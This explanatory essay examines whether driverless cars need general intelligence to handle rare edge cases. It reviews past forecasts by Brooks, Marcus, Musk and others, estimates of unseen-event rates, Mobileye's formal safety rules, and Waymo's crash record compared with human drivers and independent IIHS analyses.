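# Does Safe Self-Driving Require General Intelligence? The Long Tail of Rare Road Situations

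## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and watch the road, as a person does in an ordinary car. For more than a decade, engineers, regulators and critics have disagreed about whether such a car can be safe without a human driver's broad understanding of the world. Hardly anyone doubts that software can keep to a lane or stop at a red light. The disagreement is about edge cases, which are rare or unforeseen road situations that nobody specifically prepared the driving system to handle. The long tail is the very large number of different edge cases, each rare, that together occur often.

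In a recent example, three driverless taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Most people seeing that closure for the first time would have kept out of it, though nobody had trained them on it.

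Waymo's own data show that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that figure alongside a CNN analysis, which found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Both findings can be true, because a fleet can crash less often than people do and still make mistakes in situations that people usually handle well.

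### Levels and domains

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a person watches both the road and the system and takes over immediately when necessary. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving and brings the car to safety when something goes wrong, for instance by pulling over, so nobody in the car needs to pay attention. It does this only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather its maker designed it for. A Level 5 system does the same without these limits.

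A restricted domain can make Level 4 much easier to reach. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 4 label alone is therefore weak evidence of how intelligent a system is.

A Level 5 car only has to manage what a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage, so it may stop and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road. The level is based on what the maker intended the system to do, not on test results, so under the standard a Level 5 system that meets one road it cannot drive does not drop to Level 4.

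Surprises can also occur inside a domain. In remote assistance, staff at a distance give a driverless car information or suggest a path, without steering it continuously. SAE International's standard gives the example of a Level 4 car that meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and cannot get past until a person sends it a new path. In another example, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras and sees that it is an empty bag.

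### What people mean by "general intelligence"

Some people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level ability at most tasks. By that definition, driving almost certainly does not require it, since a driver doesn't need to be good at contract law or chemistry, and cars that can only drive already carry passengers in several American cities. On the forum LessWrong, a reply to kraemahz (2022), *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* ("AGI-complete" describes a problem that nobody can solve without building artificial general intelligence), similarly argued that a car needs only the kinds of decisions that people make in a few seconds.

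A narrower meaning is broad generalisation within driving. The distinction comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which arranges systems by how far they can go beyond what they have already met:

- Local generalisation is the handling of new examples of a familiar kind, after dense practice on that kind. A classifier that tells unseen photographs of cats from unseen photographs of dogs does this.
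- Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a Level 5 car and a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
- Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks in unfamiliar fields. Chollet uses "general intelligence" for this alone.

Under these definitions, a Level 5 car almost necessarily needs broad generalisation, but it does not need general intelligence. What a Level 4 car needs depends on how many unexpected situations can arise in its domain. Chollet classed the deep learning of 2019 as local generalisation, which needs examples packed densely across every situation the system will face, and he thought that impractical for Level 5. He cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a model to drive by plain imitation, but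 he allowed that later methods might generalise better.

Chollet recounts that in the 1970s many people thought chess demanded the full range of human reasoning, and that IBM's Deep Blue then beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without most of it. Driving may likewise be a task that people do with general intelligence and machines do some other way. But Chollet also argues that developers can achieve high skill at a known task with enough data or built-in knowledge, so high skill doesn't prove that a system can adapt. On that reasoning, a good crash record shows that a car copes with the roads it has driven, but it is weaker evidence about a road scene that neither the car nor its engineers have met.

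The remaining meaning is general world knowledge, borrowed from a model pretrained on huge amounts of text and images. A car with such a model on board might know something about funerals, floods and road crews that no driving engineer put there. Chollet counts pretraining among the ways to bring outside knowledge into a test, so he would not take good results that rest on it as a sign of intelligence. For safety, the origin of the knowledge hardly matters if it makes the car wait for a funeral. In this sense, the question is whether the car can draw on the knowledge in time and whether it acts on it, which experiments can test.

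People switch between these meanings without noticing. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues write that the distinctive challenge of Level 4 is to train several narrow AIs, and that of Level 5 is to have "a general AI system". Their example is a car that can tell a traffic queue from a procession. That takes some knowledge of processions and the ability to apply it to the street ahead, but not the ability to learn any task a person can.

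### The argument, and how people resist it

Writers made the case in various forms long before driverless taxis reached the streets. In bare outline it runs:

1. A car that drives without supervision will meet situations that its makers did not foresee.
2. Handling those situations safely takes common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and consequences that lets someone judge a new situation without special training.
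3. Common sense comes only with general intelligence.
4. So a safe driverless car needs general intelligence.

The link between common sense and general intelligence is easy to leave out, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

Unforeseen situations can look ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, who has about 30 years of experience in self-driving safety, defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however ordinary it looks to people. In his best example, a person stands with a hand on a pole that bears a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A training set may contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still lack the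 combination that matters. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* makes a stronger claim, that the AI in these cars cannot understand a situation or its context at all. The argument does not need this claim, and a car that handled Koopman's scene correctly would not settle whether it is true.

Several replies dispute the claim that a self-driving car will meet many unforeseen situations. Developers can gather more data until few kinds of situation remain new. They can also restrict the conditions in which the car drives, and road authorities can change the road itself, for example by fitting work zones with radio transmitters that broadcast their position. Koopman thinks gathering more data will not be enough, because the possible combinations of circumstances are practically endless. He adds that developers only need to handle enough edge cases for the public to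 accept the remaining risk.

Others accept that common sense is necessary but look for it outside the car's own driving software. The car can stop and ask a person, which is what robotaxi companies do, and Koopman describes their services as hybrids of computer and human driver. This works only if the car detects that it can't handle the situation, a requirement that *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) set out early. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in exactly the cases their training covers least. Stopping can also create problems. Baron recalls in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that robotaxis angered San Francisco's emergency officials by repeatedly blocking first responders. The alternative is to get common sense from a pretrained general model, which assumes that common sense can exist without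 general intelligence.

The last reply is that people do not handle these situations well either. The LessWrong post listed hazards such as thieves dressed as road workers, cars that box the vehicle in, and people who stand in its path to delay it, and a commenter doubted that humans cope with any of them especially well. The commenter suggested having the car follow the rules people actually drive by, which differ from the written ones. Koopman says people sense that something is wrong, slow down, and give themselves time to muddle through. If that is most of what human common sense amounts to on the road, a car needs less than the argument assumes, though it still has to notice that something is wrong.

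### The arithmetic of the long tail

As an illustration, suppose one kind of event happens once every 100 million miles, a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and a person drives 13,000 miles a year.

| | The fleet | One person |
|---|---|---|
| One such kind of event | about twice a year | about once in 7,700 years |
| A thousand such kinds | about 40 times a week | about once in eight years |

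In sixty years of driving, the person meets perhaps seven or eight of these events, almost certainly each of a different kind, so a competent driver's response cannot come from practice with that kind of event. The fleet meets about 2,000 a year, so even if it handled 99% of them properly, it would mishandle about 20 a year.

Whether engineers can make a car safe by fixing the problems they find in testing depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are and how often each occurs. Koopman (2018) shows this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary cars. Both start testing with one unsafe surprise per million miles, so their failure rates don't distinguish them. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion test miles, its engineers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The other car faces 100,000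 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion test miles reveal about 1% of them, and after engineers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

A log of past events can be used to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet in the log. That chance is roughly the number of types that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of events. Good and Turing found this method while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts.

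Suppose a fleet has logged 20 odd events: six drifting plastic bags, five vans parked across a lane, four loose dogs, two fallen branches, one mattress, one horse and one funeral procession. Three types appear only once, so the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 3 in 20, or 15%. If we remove each event in turn and look for its type among the other 19, the type is missing only for the mattress, the horse and the procession, which is three times out of 20.

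*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the true chance that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For n logged events, the bound is the estimate plus (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n). At 95% confidence, the margin added to the estimate is more than 100 percentage points for 20 events, so the bound is useless and the estimate can't be trusted. The margin falls to about 11 points for 2,000 events and about 5 for 10,000.

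Collecting more events does not fix every weakness of the method. The estimate depends on what someone decides to count as a type. If the mattress and the branches all become "object in the lane", only two types appear once and the estimate drops to 10%, though nothing on the road has changed. Finer types raise the estimate, and *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) predicts that covering combinations of rare events will take ever more test driving. The method also ignores severity, so a harmless novelty counts as much as a deadly one. And it assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. Baron reports that shortly before Waymo opened its freeway service, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told an audience that on freeways "the edge cases are different". If so, a log from city streets is a poor guide to the first weeks on a freeway.

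A system can also fail in conditions that appear in the log only two or three times. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore adapts the estimate to cover conditions with too few examples as well as those with none.

### Questions to put to each failure

Arithmetic of this kind gives the rate of surprises, but it cannot show what a car lacked when it met one. For that one has to look at particular failures, and four questions apply to each:

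1. What did the car not grasp?
2. How would a competent person have grasped it?
3. What was the repair?
4. Did the repair hold in the next new instance?

Asking what a competent person would have known makes the comparison fair. The answer may be common sense or a local custom that a visitor would also miss, and sometimes a competent person would have failed too. The kind of repair matters because a new map entry, a narrower operating domain, more training examples and a call to a remote assistant each put the missing understanding in a different place.

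The word "new" in the last question relies on Chollet's distinction. If a car fails at one work zone and later drives correctly past the same cones in the same lane, its engineers may have given it a solution for that site. A closure on another road with a different layout is a better test. CBS News reports that, according to California's DMV, the November freeway incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

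## Predictions that driving would need human-like intelligence

Some forecasts about self-driving cars made years before the Burlingame closure were precise enough to score. The score often depends on whether the forecasters meant Level 4 or Level 5, which they didn't specify. In late 2026, Level 4 taxis are in service, but no Level 5 car exists.

### Reasons for expecting a human-like driver

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) took the examples in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* from Cambridgeport, the part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he lived. Its one-way streets are so narrow that one stopped vehicle blocks them. Whether to sound the horn depends on why the vehicle has stopped. A soft toot will move a driver who is texting, and a loud one may shame a plumber into parking legally, but any horn is rude to someone helping a frail person out of a car. It makes sense to take another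 street to avoid a rubbish lorry, which will stop again within yards, but to stay behind a delivery van, which probably won't.

Another morning, Brooks reached the end of his street and found roadworks blocking the only legal turn, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get out. An empty car would have to break the law or join a growing queue of empty cars. He doubted that any deep-learning network of the time could follow the gestures a police officer would use to clear that queue.

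Few of these examples involve much danger. A car that waits behind the plumber's van delays and irritates people but hurts nobody, so the essay is better evidence that a simple car would be a nuisance than that it would be unsafe. Brooks still suspected at the end that "we will end up wanting our cars to be as intelligent as a human". He had said at the start that he would not really distinguish Level 4 from Level 5.

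A commenter, Brad, objected that engineers put every odd event into a simulator and test a thousand variants, that a stuck car can call a control centre, and that an empty car can keep off streets it handles badly. Brooks replied that all these problems would get solved, but slowly, and that in his neighbourhood no car could avoid the difficult streets. Answering another reader, he guessed that remote operators would be part of the solution, as they already were for hospital delivery robots. Brad and Brooks disagreed mostly about how long solving these problems would take. Waymo's service now relies on two of the three methods Brad described, remote help and a restricted area. Brooks's answer about remote operators matters for how he later scored his predictions.

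In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes a November 2025 incident outside his San Francisco house that was close to his blocked-street example. A FedEx truck had stopped on a steep street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift gate. An empty Waymo came downhill and tried to squeeze past, apparently without having seen the FedEx driver. Brooks had to walk straight at the car three times to make it back up. He thought any human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have turned round. The Waymo eventually turned round, and he infers that a remote worker told it to. This case did involve danger, and the car's mistake was to try again each time the way looked clear.

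Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in a 2016 interview that machine learning works only when the world resembles the training data, and that people fill the gaps by reasoning. He reprinted the interview in August 2023 in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*. His example was a parade. Someone who has hardly ever seen one sees the crowd and decides to stop and wait. A car might do the same, or the crowd might confuse it because it does not match what the car has learned about individual pedestrians. Marcus also doubted that a system trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto would cope with New York. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the wider case for giving machines common sense in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*.

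The parade is a weaker example than it looks, because a car that stops for any large thing it can't classify will also wait for a parade. Understanding what a parade is becomes useful once the car has stopped and has to judge whether the parade is over or whether to find another route.

Marcus published the 2023 post days after California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, operate around the clock across San Francisco. Within a week, one driverless car got stuck in concrete and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. Marcus acknowledged that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016, but maintained that nobody had worked out how to handle edge cases and called the expansion "insane".

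For a while, events seemed to prove Marcus right. General Motors suspended Cruise's service late in 2023 and closed the company in December 2024. Between those dates, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" by the authorities' decision to order robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo, which faced the same streets and the same kinds of surprise, was running services in five cities by the end of 2025. Marcus's argument applied equally to both companies, so it can't explain why Cruise failed and Waymo grew. His narrower claim, that there is always something new, fits Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones in 2026 well, but he attached no failure rate to it, so it can't be used to judge how safe the cars are.

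### Does driving need general intelligence, or only the reverse?

In May 2019 Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that driving is a lower bound on human-level intelligence, and a very low one. A machine with human-level general intelligence could certainly drive a car, he reasoned, so it cannot arrive before machines can drive. Brooks wrote that a self-driving car "does not need to have general human level intelligence", though readers easily mistake his argument for the claim that it does.

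Even if every general intelligence could drive, a good driver would not have to be a general intelligence. When one reader agreed with Brooks that the lack of AGI was holding cars back, he answered that he had not said so. Asked about true Level 5 driving on roads that nobody has modified, he was "not so sure" that it required full AGI, and allowed that he might be too optimistic. So by 2019 he was more cautious than in the suspicion that closed his 2017 essay.

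Brooks based his estimate of when AGI would arrive on a forecast from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project before it became Waymo and was by then chief executive of the start-up Aurora. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took that as the time until Level 5 and concluded that AGI must be at least as far off.

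Urmson's figure is weak support for Brooks's inference. Another commenter quoted an April 2019 interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a phase-in over the next 30 to 50. A phase-in takes time partly because companies have to build the cars, and Brooks's inference depends on when a car can first drive anywhere, not on when such cars fill the roads. Engineers who forecast driving also normally assume familiar kinds of engineering. If somebody built AGI first, it could drive at once, and the forecast would be wrong. The lower bound on AGI's arrival is logically sound, but it is informative only to someone who already trusts the forecast about cars.

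Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who left Meta to found AMI, makes a similar argument. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that large language models would not lead to real intelligence, and cited the absence of Level 5 cars and domestic robots, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. When Musk announced in November that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there were not even fully self-driving cars yet, according to a Telugu report in Andhrajyothy (2026). Waymo's taxis don't refute his argument because he is talking about Level 5.

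His reason is that people learn to drive much faster than machines do. According to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, a teenager learns the basics in about 20 hours because they already know how physical things behave and that steering into a wall will wreck the car. A machine without that inner model needs millions of simulated miles and thousands of crashes.

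The comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is a good argument about learning, in line with Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one, but it has less to do with safety. A company can collect the millions of miles and needs to do so only once, because every car in the fleet then runs the same software. A teenager after 20 hours has only the basics, and robotaxis are held to a higher standard. The comparison matters most for situations that the millions of miles left out, where the teenager's knowledge of walls, crowds and wet concrete still applies.

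### The dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the most specific promises. Victor Luckerson of The Ringer collected four of them, which Brooks quotes:

- In 2015, Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017 and regulatory approval a year later.
- In 2016, a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017.
- In 2017, people would be able to sleep safely in their Teslas in about two years.
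- In April 2019, a million Teslas would be on the road the next year with hardware so reliable that nobody would need to pay attention.

All four deadlines passed without what was promised. Brooks responded at the time to the last promise, which is close to Level 5, by predicting that on 31 December 2020 no Tesla taxis would be taking the public through ordinary traffic without a safety driver, which proved correct. Tesla's first taxi service started in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. That October Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double a fleet of 30.

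In July 2021 Musk offered a reason for the delays, writing on Twitter that generalised self-driving was a hard problem because it "requires solving a large part of real-world AI", and that he had not expected it to be so hard. This was very close to the sceptics' view, though Musk was the most prominent optimist. He argues for building cars with cameras alone because people drive with eyes and a brain, according to Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik*. That argument may justify relying on cameras, but it doesn't establish how much of the brain's ability a car needs.

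Urmson's record is better, though mixed. In September 2017 he expected fleets of self-driving cars on some roads within five years but didn't expect them to take over completely for at least 30, according to Recode's *Chris Urmson, CEO, Aurora* (2017). Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, so his five-year prediction came true on a small scale. He overestimated how large the fleets would be. In early 2019 he expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, but an estimate from August 2025 put Waymo's whole fleet at a little over 1,800.

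He was not alone in that. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were for dates up to 2025, and on 1 January 2026 he counted none of the 18 as fulfilled, even late. Brooks chose the list and judges the results himself, but a looser judge would still find that most of the predictions missed their dates.

Brooks also published dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if it happens early. One that arguably failed was that, before 2032, no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not count it as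 a miss, because remote staff help the cars and because the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would.

The second objection is fair given the wording of the forecast. The first is harder to accept, because in 2017 Brooks expected remote operators to be part of the solution. He replies that "self-driving" originally meant no human input at all, even from a distance, and that companies do not publish how often their staff step in. By the summer of 2026 he had relaxed this rule. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts services with remote help as driverless when judging a different forecast, that 50 of the 100 biggest American cities will not have driverless taxis before 2028. He still excludes cars with a safety driver in a front seat. Even under the relaxed rule, he already considers that forecast correct, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned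 ten for 2026. The forecast closest to his original essay, that driverless taxis will not operate on all the streets of Cambridgeport before 2035, still has years to run.

### Limits and formal rules instead of understanding

The most accurate of these forecasts so far came from inside the industry. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 13 November 2018 that driverless cars would always have constraints. He did not expect them ever to work in all weather without some "user interaction", according to Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018). Eight days later he told CNN (2018) that Level 5 was impossible, and also unnecessary because people so rarely want to drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile. He said Waymo's cars would work on familiar roads in designated areas, which would grow.

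The areas did grow, and by November 2025 Waymo was running driverless cars throughout a 260-square-mile corridor from San Francisco to San Jose. They can also shrink. Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents, well before the ban in November. Krafcik gave no reason related to general intelligence, and his forecast doesn't depend on one. Restricting the area prevents only some surprises, however, since the freeway incidents happened on roads that Waymo had chosen to include.

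Amnon Shashua, a founder of the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technologist, proposed another way round the problem in 2017. They thought it impractical to prove safety by piling up test miles, partly because each change to the software would restart the count. Instead they wrote down in mathematics what a careful driver owes to others, in a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule fixes the minimum gap to the car ahead by assuming the worst about both cars. If both travel at speed v, the gap is:

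vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v² / 2B

Here the follower takes time ρ to react, during which it may accelerate at a, and then brakes at only b, while the car ahead brakes at its hardest, B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), the follower takes half a second to react, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The follower then needs about 68 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 25, so the gap must be at least 43 metres.

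A car that keeps this gap will not run into the car in front, whatever made that car brake, and keeping the gap takes no common sense. This protects the car from many surprises, including ones nobody has listed, and is the best argument against the idea that every rare event demands understanding. But the guarantee depends on the car perceiving the road correctly, and the rules concern collisions with other road users. A car can keep every required distance and still drive past the cones into a closed lane because it has misread where it is allowed to go.

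### The claims in late 2026

| Claim | What would have refuted it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2017: cars at Level 4 or 5 are far off and may need human-like intelligence | Driverless taxis without such intelligence | Wrong on Level 4 in set areas with remote help; open on Level 5 |
| Brooks, 2019: AGI cannot arrive before machines can drive | An AGI that cannot drive | Stands as logic, but gives no date |
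| Marcus, 2023: nobody has solved edge cases | A fleet that copes with new situations without repeated repairs | Stands, but did not stop Waymo from expanding |
| Urmson, 2017: fleets on some roads in five years, no full takeover for at least 30 | No fleets by 2022, or a takeover before 2047 | First half right; second half open |
| Krafcik, 2018: some limits will always remain | A car that drives anywhere in any weather | Stands |
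| LeCun, 2026: AI lacks the understanding that Level 5 needs | A Level 5 car built with today's methods | Stands; does not concern Level 4 |
| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas that need no attention by 2020 | The end of 2020 without them | Wrong |
| Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017: formal rules and engineering can make driving safe | Serious crashes that cars cause while perceiving correctly and obeying the rules | Open; misread work zones fall outside the rules |

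## Waymo's crash record without a driver

Waymo built its service within the kind of limits Krafcik described. Its crash record is the best evidence so far of how safely a car without human-like understanding can drive on roads its maker chooses.

### Making the problem smaller

Waymo's safety statistics cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, none of which gets much snow. The cars carry an HD map, a detailed stored map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals that the software compares with sensor data. Because the map supplies the layout of each junction, the software can deal mainly with what has moved or changed. The map helps least where road crews have recently changed the layout.

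The cars also combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* describes the fifth-generation system, in use since 2020, which has cameras on the roof and radar around the body. The software can detect a solid object and its distance without identifying it, so the car can still stop for it.

Waymo's driverless cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to company figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. Waymo first offered the public freeway rides in November 2025 and withdrew from freeways six months later.

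By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports over 500,000 paid rides a week. Its figure of two million driverless miles a week looks too low, because the same article says the total grew by 50 million miles in one quarter. That is nearly 4 million miles a week, close to the figure of more than 4 million in Waymo (2026).

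### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, under a 2021 rule called the Standing General Order. For years the rule covered even light scrapes, which human drivers rarely report, so a raw count would be unfair to Waymo. On its safety page, Waymo therefore compares crashes by outcomes that both sets of records usually capture:

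- Any injury: someone in the crash reports an injury, however slight.
- Airbag deployment: an airbag goes off in any of the vehicles.
- Serious injury or worse: the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles because counting crashes would make its cars look twice as bad as human drivers with the same record. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that collides with another car after 100 miles has also crashed once in 100 miles.

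Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a tenth of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.4. If Waymo drives half its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 4. A Waymo rate of 1 would be 58% below 2.4 but 75% below 4.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. The corrected human rate is 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for the other two outcomes. Some of those crashes probably go unreported too, which makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo.

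Waymo's crash count includes crashes regardless of fault. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo's rules use the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so a crash like this counts against it. The figures for human drivers also include crashes they didn't cause.

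The published figures imply that Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from Waymo's small count. At 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

### What the figures show

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published their first comparison after 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The team's peer-reviewed follow-up at 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

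The next updates came from the company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the exact mileage as of the end of 2025, and Waymo (2026) gives the reductions as of that date.

| Rider-only miles | Data through | Serious injury or worse | Airbag deployment | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
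| Over 220 million | March 2026 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The 95% figure that Waymo was citing in November 2026 matches the June data. Both updates imply about three serious crashes. The figure rose from 94% because the fleet drove another 50 million miles without adding one, so the rise doesn't show that the cars improved. The count could still rise, since Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The injury figure is based on far more crashes, about 180, and has not changed as the service expanded to new areas and airports.

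The breakdown by type for injury crashes through June 2026 is more informative than the totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Intersection and single-vehicle crashes often involve a driver who didn't look, went too fast or had been drinking. A car that always monitors the road and keeps to the speed limit avoids most of them without understanding much about the world. Most of the harm on ordinary streets therefore seems to come from lapses in familiar situations.

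Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of those another vehicle hits the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half the time while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. When Waymo's own driving contributed to a crash, it was almost always because the car was too cautious.

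### Independent checks

Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers. They read crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, which let them avoid Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Of 736 crashes across all the companies, they judged 22% to be reportable or possibly reportable. They then compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower for all reportable crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries.

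The two studies' agreement on injuries is reassuring, but they compare Waymo with very different human benchmarks. The IIHS benchmark is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's 3.77, and the gap is wider in San Francisco, at 1.27 against 6.71. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts its cars serve and adds unreported crashes, while IIHS uses the whole urban area without either adjustment. IIHS also calculates a much lower injury rate for Waymo's cars because it excludes minor cases, and the two differences largely cancel out. They cancel out less fully in San Francisco, where the reduction is 76% on the IIHS figures and 90% on Waymo's. In Austin, Waymo did 3% worse than human drivers in the IIHS study, a result based on two Waymo crashes.

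Empty cars account for some of Waymo's advantage. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 reportable driverless crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates this effect for driverless cars from all companies. About 28% of the driverless crashes in the study caused an injury, against 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag figures show much the same reduction. That is a good answer for crash rates, but it doesn't address Jang's finding about how often a crash hurts someone.

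Both outside studies still depend on what the companies report. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but no national rule requires operators to do so, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator. The operators also write the crash narratives, and when Jang had a language model classify them, it tended to adopt the operators' framing. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model agreed in only seven. Anyone can download Waymo's data and repeat its calculations, but that doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale" and criticised the federal data as inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

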